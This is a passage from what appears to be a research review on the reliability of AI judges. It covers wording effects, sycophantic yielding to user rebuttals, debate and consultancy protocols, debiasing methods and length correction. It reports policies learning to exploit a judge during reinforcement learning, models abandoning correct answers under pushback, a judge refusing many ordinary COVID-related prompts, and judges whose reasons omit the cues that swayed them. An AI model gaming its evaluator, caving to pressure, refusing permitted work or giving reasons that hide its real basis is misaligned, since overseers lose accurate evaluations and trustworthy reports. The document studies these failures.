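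The first-person prompt told the model that it had written the post and asked whether the reply had changed its view. The third-person prompt told it to act as an impartial observer and predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. Eight models answered both prompts: DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5.

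In the first-person condition, the models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. As observers, all eight models accepted fewer replies, whether or not those replies had persuaded the real posters.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. In the first person, it wrongly rejected successful replies in 8.0% of all cases and wrongly accepted unsuccessful ones in 37.6%. As an observer, it made the first error in 38.2% of cases and the second in 8.6%. Since half of the replies were successful, it must have accepted about 80% of all replies in the first person and 20% as an observer. Yet its total error rate rose only from 45.6% to 46.8%. Its odds of accepting a successful reply were 1.7 times its odds of accepting an unsuccessful one in the first person and 1.5 times as an observer. The change in perspective therefore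 affected how often it accepted replies far more than how well it distinguished successful replies from unsuccessful ones.

The model accepted 80% of replies in one set of answers and 20% in the other, and the two sets agreed on 41% of replies. That is about the highest agreement these rates allow, so nearly every changed verdict must have gone from acceptance to rejection. An observer might reasonably be more cautious, because people seldom abandon an opinion after one reply. The prompt didn't include the actual success rate of these replies, which was 50%.

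The researchers also estimated how features of a reply affected its odds of success with people and with the models in the first person. An odds ratio above 1 means that more of the feature goes with a higher chance of success. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies that used words not found in the original post did better with people (odds ratio 1.15) but worse with models (0.91). Confident wording helped with people (1.07) but had no clear effect on models (1.01).

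The odds ratios of 1.05 for models and 1.06 for people don't support the paper's claim that models also respond more than people to formatting such as bullet points. Only the models' figure was statistically significant, but the researchers had verdicts from eight models on each reply and from only one poster.

Most of these weights moved closer to the human ones when the models acted as observers, so taking that perspective seems to have affected more than their general readiness to accept. The length of the original post mattered less, for example, but the effect of the reply's length moved further from the human figure.

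After the switch, acceptance fell by about 24 to 26 percentage points for replies that appealed to reason and by 14 to 20 points for those that relied only on emotion or credibility. The second group was small and unusual, making up only about 3% of the replies, so the difference is only weak evidence that observers give less weight to logical arguments. An appeal to reason can also be weak. None of these figures measures the strength effect, because neither prompt asked which reply had the better reasons and the posters' marks record which replies persuaded them.

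### A user's rebuttal or a side-by-side comparison

Questions with known answers are a better, though still indirect, test of whether a setting helps a model recognise good reasoning. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects including logic, medicine and common sense. One question asked which fallacy someone commits by answering an argument with "Yeah, right". Llama 4 Maverick chose appeal to indignation, while DeepSeek V3 chose horse laugh, which means dismissing an argument with ridicule.

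Kim and Khashabi then presented the other model's reasoning in two ways. In conversation, it appeared as the user's reply challenging the model's first answer. In the side-by-side comparison, the model saw both answers in a single prompt and had to decide which was correct. In every case, exactly one of the two answers was correct.

The table gives the percentage of challenges that each model accepted. The odds ratios, calculated from these percentages, compare each model's odds of accepting a right challenge with its odds of accepting a wrong one.

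| Model | Conversation: right / wrong challenge | Odds ratio | Side by side: right / wrong challenge | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.6 / 27.5 | 2.2 | 41.1 / 22.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0 / 23.5 | 3.1 | 39.7 / 13.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.1 / 20.8 | 3.5 | 39.7 / 16.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 80.3 / 66.5 | 2.1 | 73.6 / 56.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.6 / 26.8 | 2.4 | 54.5 / 35.7 | 2.2 |
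| Llama 3.3-70B | 91.6 / 80.3 | 2.7 | 69.7 / 43.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.6 / 49.6 | 4.2 | 55.6 / 25.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.1 / 66.7 | 4.1 | 71.3 / 35.5 | 4.5 |

Seven of the eight models accepted more challenges in conversation than side by side, although the difference for DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini accepted fewer. The effect on Llama 3.3-70B was large enough to matter in practice, since it gave up a correct answer 80% of the time in conversation and 43% of the time side by side.

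Kim and Khashabi recommend the side-by-side setting because it has a better correction rate, the share of right challenges accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. This averaged 24.6 points side by side and 21.1 in conversation. But almost all of the improvement came from Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Scout, which accepted so many challenges in conversation that the two shares could not differ much. The odds ratios, which are less sensitive to high acceptance rates, rose for five models and fell for three, and their geometric mean rose only from 2.9 to 3.1. Most of these models changed their answers more readily in conversation but were about as good at distinguishing right challenges from wrong ones.

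Even that ability only partly reflects how they weigh arguments. When the challenge consisted only of an answer, with no reasoning, the average correction rate was still 15.2 points, presumably because models were less sure of their wrong answers and so more willing to drop them. Full reasoning raised the rate by about 6 points, which is closer to the effect of the argument itself.

When a user challenged an answer without giving a reason, the wording strongly affected how often models accepted the challenge. On average, they accepted 24.1% of challenges when the user supplied an answer and asked the model to consider it along with its earlier analysis, and 84.5% when the user wrote "The answer should be" followed by the same answer. The second wording sounds more like a correction from someone who knows, or even an instruction, and a model trained to be helpful may treat it that way.

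In the side-by-side setting, the models also had to write an analysis of both lines of reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas in the conversational setting they had to give only a letter. Some of the difference in results may therefore be due to the written analysis rather than the conversation. Requiring the same analysis in both settings would remove this problem.

Kim and Khashabi examined the quality of the reasoning in conversation by having Gemini 2.5 Flash score both arguments in 319 pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the other argument when it had persuaded the model and 2.58 points lower when it had not. Better-rated reasoning was thus more likely to win, though the ratings came from another model. The acceptance rates alone can't show whether the setting changed how much weight the model gave to reasoning, but repeating this analysis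 for the side-by-side verdicts would.

### The burden of proof in a judge's prompt

A prompt can also decide which side gets the benefit of the doubt. The main judge prompt that Elasky and colleagues used for their programming debates contained four clauses about how to reach a verdict:

- trace the program through an example before deciding;
- treat the proposer's defence of its own program as biased;
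- find a concrete input on which the program fails before calling it wrong;
- lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

Elasky and colleagues call these clauses sceptical, but the last two favour the proposer.

They had noticed that the Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes rejected a program after a full debate even though both debaters had called it correct. The judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. They removed all four clauses and had the judge assess the same transcripts again, then did the same with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as the judge. The debaters were Qwen3.5-122B throughout. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

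| What the judge read | 35B, original prompt | 35B, simpler prompt | 122B, original prompt | 122B, simpler prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

The change mainly helped the 35B judge when there was no critic, although it was meant to address a failure in debates. That judge's score rose by 0.085 with the answer alone and 0.082 after consultancy, but by at most 0.014 with a critic. The 122B judge's scores changed by no more than 0.015 in any format.

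Elasky and colleagues suggest that the original clauses had led the smaller judge to overrule correct programs, but this can explain only part of the improvement under the simpler prompt. After consultancy under the original prompt, the judge rejected only 35 correct programs and approved 160 wrong ones. Fixing all 35 rejections and changing nothing else would have raised macro-F1 from about 0.70 to 0.73. It rose to 0.77, so the judge must also have rejected more of the wrong programs.

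The clauses that favoured the proposer are a more likely cause. Without a critic, a judge that needs a concrete failing input before it can reject a program has to find one itself. In a debate, the critic can supply one, which would also explain why removing the clauses made so little difference there. This is a guess, since the researchers removed all four together, but removing them one at a time would test it.

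A simpler prompt isn't always better. When gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B, it lowered macro-F1 in every format, by 0.024 to 0.069. Part of the drop may come from formatting errors rather than worse judgment, because the longer prompt had apparently also helped this judge format its output. With the simpler prompt, the share of verdicts in a readable format after debates fell from over 99% to 87%.

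The wording of the judge's prompt can affect a comparison of protocols. With the 35B judge, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points of macro-F1 under the original prompt and by 7.3 points under the simpler one, although the debaters, problems and transcripts were the same. About half of the original advantage therefore came from a prompt that suited consultancy badly. With the 122B judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

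Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for the 35B judge. But a third prompt might help consultancy further, or help debate, and the experiment doesn't identify the best prompt for either. When both protocols use the same prompt, the result depends partly on which protocol that prompt suits better. A fairer comparison would choose the best prompt for each protocol on one set of problems and test both protocols on another.

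## Verdicts that change under equivalent wordings

A judge that rejects more programs when its prompt shifts the burden of proof may just be following instructions. But when two prompts ask for the same verdict on the same text, the answer to one determines what the answer to the other should be, so following instructions can't explain a change in verdict.

### Yes to a question and yes to its opposite

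Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judge models to decide whether an answer was truthful, whether a text was toxic, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave practical help with a forbidden goal. The last task had 300 items and the others had 1,000 each. In separate runs, every judge answered a positive question, such as whether a text was toxic, and its negation, whether the text was non-toxic.

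One response outlined a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. When asked whether the response gave concrete, actionable guidance, GPT-5 answered "yes" and pointed to the response's details about missions and weapons. When asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, GPT-5 contradicted its first verdict by answering "yes" again, on the grounds that the description was generic.

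Hwang and colleagues call this post hoc rationalisation. However, the prompt asked for the reason before the verdict, and the two runs were separate, so GPT-5 had no contradiction to resolve. The outline may be a borderline case, with some specific parts and some vague ones, and each question may have drawn the model's attention to the parts that supported a "yes".

Let $p_{11}$ be the share of items where the judge says "yes" to both questions and $p_{00}$ the share where it says "no" to both. The judge's inconsistency is $p_{11}+p_{00}$. Its tendency to agree is the share of "yes" answers across both wordings, minus 50%. A consistent judge says "yes" exactly once per pair, so its tendency to agree is zero however many of the texts are toxic. The tendency to agree equals $(p_{11}-p_{00})/2$, so we can estimate $p_{11}$ and $p_{00}$ from the published figures.

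| Judge | Average inconsistency | Tendency to agree (points) | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 66.3% | +0.2 | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 23.7% | +2.2 | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.9% | +2.4 | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.5% | −18.2 | 11.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4% | −3.5 | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.0% | +2.2 | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
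| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 | 1.0% | 3.7% |

The last two columns are estimates that weight tasks by size and assume that nearly all answers were readable. The average inconsistency weights the four tasks equally, so the columns do not add up exactly.

Every judge gave contradictory verdicts on some items, and small models did so most often. But size only roughly predicts how often this happens. Qwen2.5-14B gave contradictory verdicts on 71% of the toxicity items but only 4% of the grammar items.

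A judge that answered at random would contradict itself half of the time. Llama 3.2-1B contradicted itself on 92% of the grammar items, too often to be explained by chance. It may have favoured one word throughout that task, or responded to "correct" and "incorrect" as if they were the same question. Its overall tendency to agree was close to zero, so it did not simply answer "yes" to everything.

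All four Llama models leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI models towards "no". Among the Qwen models, the 3B, 7B and 14B versions leaned towards "no" and the others towards "yes". These tendencies look small except in Qwen2.5-3B, but they account for many of the contradictions in the larger models. About four fifths of Llama 3.3-70B's contradictions were "yes" to both wordings, and about four fifths of GPT-5's were "no" to both. Errors that were equally likely under either wording would have split about evenly between the two kinds of contradiction.

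To check how much inconsistency was random, Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts. Its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, far below the 5.7% for opposite wordings. They did not repeat the check for the other 13 judges. The check is needed even when a model's temperature is set to zero, which is meant to remove randomness from its output. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts twice at temperature zero. The outcome (a win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point.

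### A labelling error that looked like instability

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested judges on paraphrases instead of negations. Their consistency score is the share of paired prompts that receive the same label:

$$\text{JSS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta\big(j(p_i),\,j(p'_i)\big).$$

Here $j(p_i)$ and $j(p'_i)$ are the judge's labels under two wordings, and $\delta$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In an early version with nine judges, the score for factuality was about 0.63, so the judges' labels seemed to change on about 37% of items after a simple rewording.

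One of the five wordings was the cause. Four asked whether the response was accurate, while the other asked whether it contained errors. A judge that considered a response accurate should therefore have answered "yes" to the four and "no" to the other, but the score counted those answers as a disagreement.

Six of the nine judges scored exactly 0.630, and two more were within 0.002 of it. A perfectly consistent judge could get the same score. Of the 125 pairs, 50 combined a reversed wording with a normal one, and the researchers had already removed six pairs as not equivalent. If all six were reversed pairs, 44 of the remaining 119 were still reversed, and such a judge would give matching answers only on the other 75, which gives $75/119 = 0.630$.

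The error also distorted the ranking. Mistral 7B had the highest uncorrected score, 0.714. After the researchers corrected for the reversed labels, it had the lowest, 0.882, while the other eight models scored 1.000. Mistral had apparently sometimes given the reversed question the same label as the normal one, a mistake that the uncorrected scoring counted as consistency.

The similarity of the scores suggested that something was wrong, since models as different as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1-70B would be unlikely to change their verdicts at the same rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn the data behind these scores and rebuilt the benchmark without reversed questions. They still infer that a rate shared by every model comes from the test itself.

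The early version also contained an error that made judges look too stable. Eight of the nine chose answer A in every preference comparison, whatever the wording, and so scored a perfect 1.000. The researchers suspected either a bias towards the first answer or a fault in the dataset. The rebuilt benchmark showed each pair in both orders, and the typical judge chose A about half the time. This suggests the dataset was at fault, although the judges and items had also changed.

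Scoring can also exaggerate the effect of wording when models answer questions instead of judging. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity reported for such models to the heuristics used to score their answers. The researchers replaced those heuristics with a judge model, which they checked against human annotators.

Hwang and colleagues avoided the labelling error because they expected opposite answers to opposite questions. But as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, answering a reversed question partly tests comprehension. Some of the contradictions, especially in the smallest models, may therefore come from misreading a negation rather than from a change in how the judge assessed the text.

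### Subtracting ordinary inconsistency

The rebuilt benchmark contains 880 items and tests 25 judges, none from OpenAI. It has 250 statements to check for accuracy, 250 summaries to rate for coherence from 1 to 5, 250 pairs of medical passages to compare for relevance, and 130 pairs of answers to compare for overall quality. Each item appears in two wordings. For example, one coherence prompt begins "Rate the coherence of this text", while another is phrased as a question about how coherent the text is.

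Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated prompts unchanged, then compared each judge's agreement with itself on those repeats with its agreement across wordings. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factuality, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance. These averages exclude results where the judge gave the same answer to a repeated prompt less than 90% of the time. The researchers had decided that a loss below 2 points would not matter in practice. Once they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only coherence and factuality clearly exceeded that threshold.

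Much of the loss for coherence came from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. Reducing the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) cut the loss to 7.4 points. Most disagreements on the full scale were by one point.

Comparing different answer formats raises a similar problem. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a case where Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of the same scene 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The paper treats this as an inconsistency, but the verdicts agree if 3 counts as "not similar", even if both are poor.

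Among the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3, sensitivity to wording did not fall steadily with model size on any task. On coherence, Llama 3.1-8B lost 33.2 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2. However, Llama always repeated its own verdict while Gemini did so 90.2% of the time, and this difference affects the measured loss.

Suppose a judge gives label $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other. The expected change in agreement is then

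$$\sum_k p_kq_k-\frac12\left(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\right)=-\frac12\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2.$$

A more erratic judge can appear less sensitive to wording. Suppose a judge says "yes" to an item 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other. Its answers agree 66% of the time across wordings and, on average, 70% of the time when the same wording is repeated, a loss of only 4 points. A judge without any randomness that changed its answer on 20% of items would lose 20 points.

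When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sent it prompts in batches of fifty, its sensitivity score also improved even though it became less reliable. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. Its agreement on repeated prompts fell further, from 99.8% to 68.4%, so the measured loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

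A rewording can also affect whether a judge gives a usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the relevance prompts, which concerned COVID-19, while Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet gave unreadable answers nearly three times as often under one wording as under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't treat Sonnet's 15.8-point loss on relevance as evidence about wording.

### Noise, leaning and changed weights

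A judge can give two different verdicts on the same text for at least three reasons. Its verdicts may vary even when the prompt stays the same. It may lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Or the new wording may change the weight the judge gives to argument strength, which is $b_q$ in the earlier equation for accepting an argument. Only a change in this weight means that the judge has become better or worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

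The three judges below are invented. Each answers two questions about an argument, whether it supports its conclusion and whether it fails to support it. The percentages show how often each judge accepts strong and weak arguments, counting a "no" to the second question as acceptance. Half the arguments are strong, and each verdict is an independent random draw at the rate shown.

| Judge | Positive wording: strong / weak | Negated wording: strong / weak | Tendency to agree (points) | Contradictions | Loss beyond repetition (points) |
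|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Erratic | 80 / 40 | 80 / 40 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Leans towards "yes" | 90 / 60 | 60 / 20 | +17.5 | 49% | 12.5 |
| Changes its weighing | 80 / 40 | 60 / 60 | 0 | 48% | 4 |

The judge that leans towards "yes" has the highest inconsistency and by far the largest loss. Yet for both this judge and the erratic one, the odds of accepting a strong argument are six times the odds of accepting a weak one under either wording.

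The judge that changes its weighing has the more serious fault, because it no longer distinguishes strong arguments from weak ones under the negated wording. But it has no overall tendency to agree, and its loss is only 4 points, compared with 12.5 for the judge that leans towards "yes". If the first judge always repeated its own verdicts, the same acceptance rates would imply a loss of at least 20 points, but that figure still wouldn't show whether a leaning or a change in weighing had caused the loss.

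Hwang and colleagues' experiment can detect a leaning towards "yes" or "no", and for GPT-5-mini it can also separate the effect of wording from noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues' design separates wording from noise for every judge with enough readable, repeatable answers, but it isn't built to measure a yes-or-no leaning because it has no negated questions. Neither study can detect a change in how much weight a judge gives to argument strength, because neither varied an argument's strength while keeping its conclusion fixed.

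Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, come closer to the design this would need, although they tested models on answering questions, not on judging. They ask, for instance, whether a legal problem belongs to a certain category and then ask the negated question, using both the right category and wrong ones. Because the correct answer switches between "yes" and "no", a model gains nothing by always agreeing. Their strictest measure counts a case as correct only if the model answers every version correctly, and each yes-or-no case has at least 54 versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 6% of cases, so a low score on this measure is not enough to show that framing has a strong effect.

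The same design could test how judges weigh arguments by replacing the right and wrong categories with strong and weak arguments. The judge would assess both under positive and negated wordings, running each prompt more than once. If the odds ratio between strong and weak arguments were lower under one wording than the other, by more than it varied between repeated runs, that wording would have reduced the weight the judge gave to argument strength.

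## Methods for making judges rely less on surface features

A method that makes a judge less sensitive to length or formatting doesn't necessarily make it better at weighing arguments. For example, a judge that declares every comparison a tie has no surface effect, but it has no strength effect either. In the model of pairwise verdicts, a useful method lowers the surface effect $b_s$ without lowering the strength effect $b_q$. Most published tests report only how often a judge agrees with people or how much it favours some feature, so we usually have to infer what happened to $b_q$.

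### Changing the prompt or combining verdicts

Soumik compared nine strategies using the five judges whose preferences for Markdown and length are reported above. One prompt asked the judge to score both answers on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict. Another required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. As before, swapping meant judging the answers in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differed. A combined strategy added swapping to a prompt that asked for both the scores and the analysis.

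The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The second is the same percentage for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has misleading surface appeal.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Swapping | Criteria | Analysis | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
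| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy clearly helped Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while no strategy made a significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. The criteria alone did not significantly help any judge, and they lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points. The combined strategy lowered it by 13. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy had the highest agreement on MT-Bench, but its lead over Claude and Llama was only six pairs out of 400. It cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, and Claude cost roughly fifteen times as much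 with the same strategy.

Swapping lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, but this was almost inevitable because the swap rule can only replace a verdict with a tie, and no pair in LLMBar counts as a tie. Apart from random variation, the rule could therefore lower a score but not raise it. On MT-Bench, people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, so the added ties could be correct. The rule never switches the winner from one answer to the other, so the 4.7-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash must have come from matching these ties, apart from random variation.

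Soumik advises against swapping on data like LLMBar. But a tie from swapping also shows that the judge's verdict depended on order, and a developer could send such pairs to a person. A developer could also average the judge's confidence over both orders, which keeps more information. If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the swap rule records a tie, while the average still favours A at 65%. Both methods need two calls to the judge per comparison.

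Step-by-step analysis helped Claude most on LLMBar, where its score rose from 74% to 87%. Claude may have gained by declaring fewer ties rather than by paying more attention to quality. On MT-Bench, it declared 98 ties with the basic prompt and 14 with the analysis. If all of its original errors on LLMBar had been ties, deciding those pairs by coin flip would have produced the same 13-point gain on average.

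The MT-Bench result is harder to explain this way, because a tie can be the correct verdict there. If Claude's 98 ties had matched people's ties only as often as chance, about 24 would have been right. Replacing all 98 with coin flips would then have left Claude with about 245 correct verdicts, compared with the 261 it got with the analysis. If its original ties were better than chance, coin flips would have left it with even fewer. So the analysis probably helped Claude identify the better answer.

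The analysis also reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. With the combined strategy, Claude agreed with people most on MT-Bench but still had a Markdown preference of +0.73. A judge can evidently agree with people more often without relying less on formatting.

No strategy reliably reduced the preference for longer answers. The table shows this preference on the fifty pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other.

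| Judge | Basic prompt | Analysis | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

GPT-4o went from neutral to clearly preferring the longer answer. Its preference rose almost as much with the analysis alone as with the combined prompt, whose criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning and so might favour length. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may make the longer answer seem more thorough. As with the basic prompt, some of this preference may be legitimate.

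A developer can instead tell the judge which feature to ignore. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a prompt that described authority bias raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on a test of that bias from 51.0% to 74.8%. The paper also tested a method in which the judge criticises its own first verdict for a named bias and then decides again. This method raised the same model's accuracy on the test of length bias from 76.4% to 91.6%. For most combinations of judge and bias, it was the most accurate method tested, ahead of a separate model trained to detect biased verdicts, though the extra steps require more computation.

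These methods require the developer to know which bias to name. They may also work less well when a model can adapt to the judge. In the reinforcement learning runs described at the start, the judge's prompt already included an instruction to ignore persuasive language, and the model still learned to exploit the judge. A warning can also make a judge overcorrect. If the worse answer in every test pair has the citations, a judge can score well by marking down all citations, including real and relevant ones, so a fair test also needs pairs in which the better answer has them.

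Combining several verdicts helps only if their errors don't all lean the same way. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. The majority of three independent verdicts will pick it $0.7^3+3(0.7^2)(0.3)$, or 78%, of the time, so voting strengthens the preference. A panel of different models may not do much better, since four of Soumik's five judges clearly preferred Markdown. Soumik also cites earlier research in which panels of interacting models amplified some biases. Averaging over a question and its negation is more promising for a judge that leans towards "yes", because that bias pushes the two verdicts in opposite directions.

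Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging. This prevents differences in formatting from influencing the judge, but it doesn't improve how well the judge assesses the reasons. Conversion could also remove something useful, such as a table that makes a calculation easier to follow.

### Whether written reasons show what moved the verdict

Asking a judge for reasons may not show a developer what produced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by labelling answers as dating from 2025 or 1950, or as coming from a person, a language model or an unknown source. The judges favoured answers with newer dates and those attributed to people, but none of their written reasons mentioned the labels.

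Marioriyad, Asgari and Ghahroodi (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found more variation. They gave six judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B, labels about an answer's source and date or its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some judges mentioned some of the labels when assessing factual answers. When judges assessed creative writing, the labels could change many verdicts without ever being mentioned in the reasons. A judge's failure to mention a label is therefore poor evidence that the label had no effect.

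In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether a different procedure could keep judges' verdicts and reasons closer to the evidence. Their five judges were Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In most of the tests, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. The researchers labelled one paraphrase as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional summarising program. Sometimes they reversed these labels or used a credible-looking badge that carried no information.

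One study compared three ways to prompt a judge. The direct prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The criteria prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The evidence-first procedure had the judge write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations. The judge couldn't edit these notes afterwards and had to base its scores, verdict and explanation on them alone.

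In one test, Tapwal and colleagues showed judges the reversed labels first and then revealed the true ones. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the direct or criteria prompt, but only 5% to 22% with the evidence-first procedure. Some of this difference may be due to ties. Without labels, the judges almost never declared a tie with the direct prompt, but did so in 82% to 94% of cases with the evidence-first procedure. Ties can't explain the whole difference, though, because the criteria prompt also led to ties in 71% to 84% of unlabelled cases, and judges using it still changed most of their verdicts.

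Padding swayed the judges more with the criteria prompt than with the direct prompt. When Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the direct prompt, 9 to 14 with the criteria prompt, and at most 2 with the evidence-first procedure. Confident wording had similar effects. The criteria of completeness and fluency may have led the judges to reward text that only looked better. The researchers don't report confidence intervals, and all five judges are small models.

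The evidence-first procedure clearly lowers the surface effect for these judges, but these pairs can't show whether a judge using it still notices when one text is better, because a tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases. Measuring this strength effect would require adding pairs in which one summary leaves out or misstates something important. The procedure also takes more time because the judge has to answer in several steps.

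The padding test gives some evidence that judges invented reasons to fit the cue. With the direct prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations matched the cue, for instance by praising padding as detail. The range was 48% to 70% with the criteria prompt and 15% to 26% with the evidence-first procedure.

The results for explanations in the label tests are harder to interpret. When a misleading label left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues report distances between explanations of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distance is defined as $(1-\cos)/2$, where the cosine measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A distance of 0.75 would therefore require a cosine of −0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. Their padding and confidence tests produced distances of only 0.08 to 0.28. The higher figures may instead be the share of explanations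 that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

Rewording alone isn't evidence of rationalisation either, because any change to a prompt can alter the phrasing of the answer. In the same tests, about 43% of Mistral's explanations used language closer to the favoured label's description than to the other label's, compared with at most about 10% for three of the five judges. Most explanations therefore didn't echo the label, which fits the silence of the explanations in the other two experiments.

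Written reasons are more useful when a developer can check them. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, as it did in the debates about hidden stories. To test whether a quoted passage affected the verdict, the developer could delete it and ask the judge again.

### Subtracting the effect of length

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

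*RainbowPO* (2024) describes the procedure. For each model, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form, the chance that model $m$ wins on instruction $x$ is

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(\theta_m+\gamma_{m,x}+\phi_m d\big).$$

Here $d$ is the difference in length, $\phi_m$ is the effect of that difference, $\theta_m$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and $\gamma_{m,x}$ adjusts for the instruction. Setting $d$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

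As an invented example without the instruction term, suppose half of a model's answers are as long as the baseline's and win 45% of the time. The other half are 200 words longer and win 65% of the time, so the raw win rate is 55%. In log odds, the two rates are −0.20 and 0.62, which gives $\theta=-0.20$ and $\phi=0.82$ per 200 words. With no length difference ($d=0$), the win rate is 45%, which puts the model behind the baseline instead of ahead of it.

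The correction is right only if the extra words made the answers no better. The regression can't tell whether the longer answers won because of their length or because they contained better reasons. If each extra unit of length usually brings $\delta$ units of argument strength, the estimated effect of length is roughly

$$\phi \approx b_s+b_q\delta.$$

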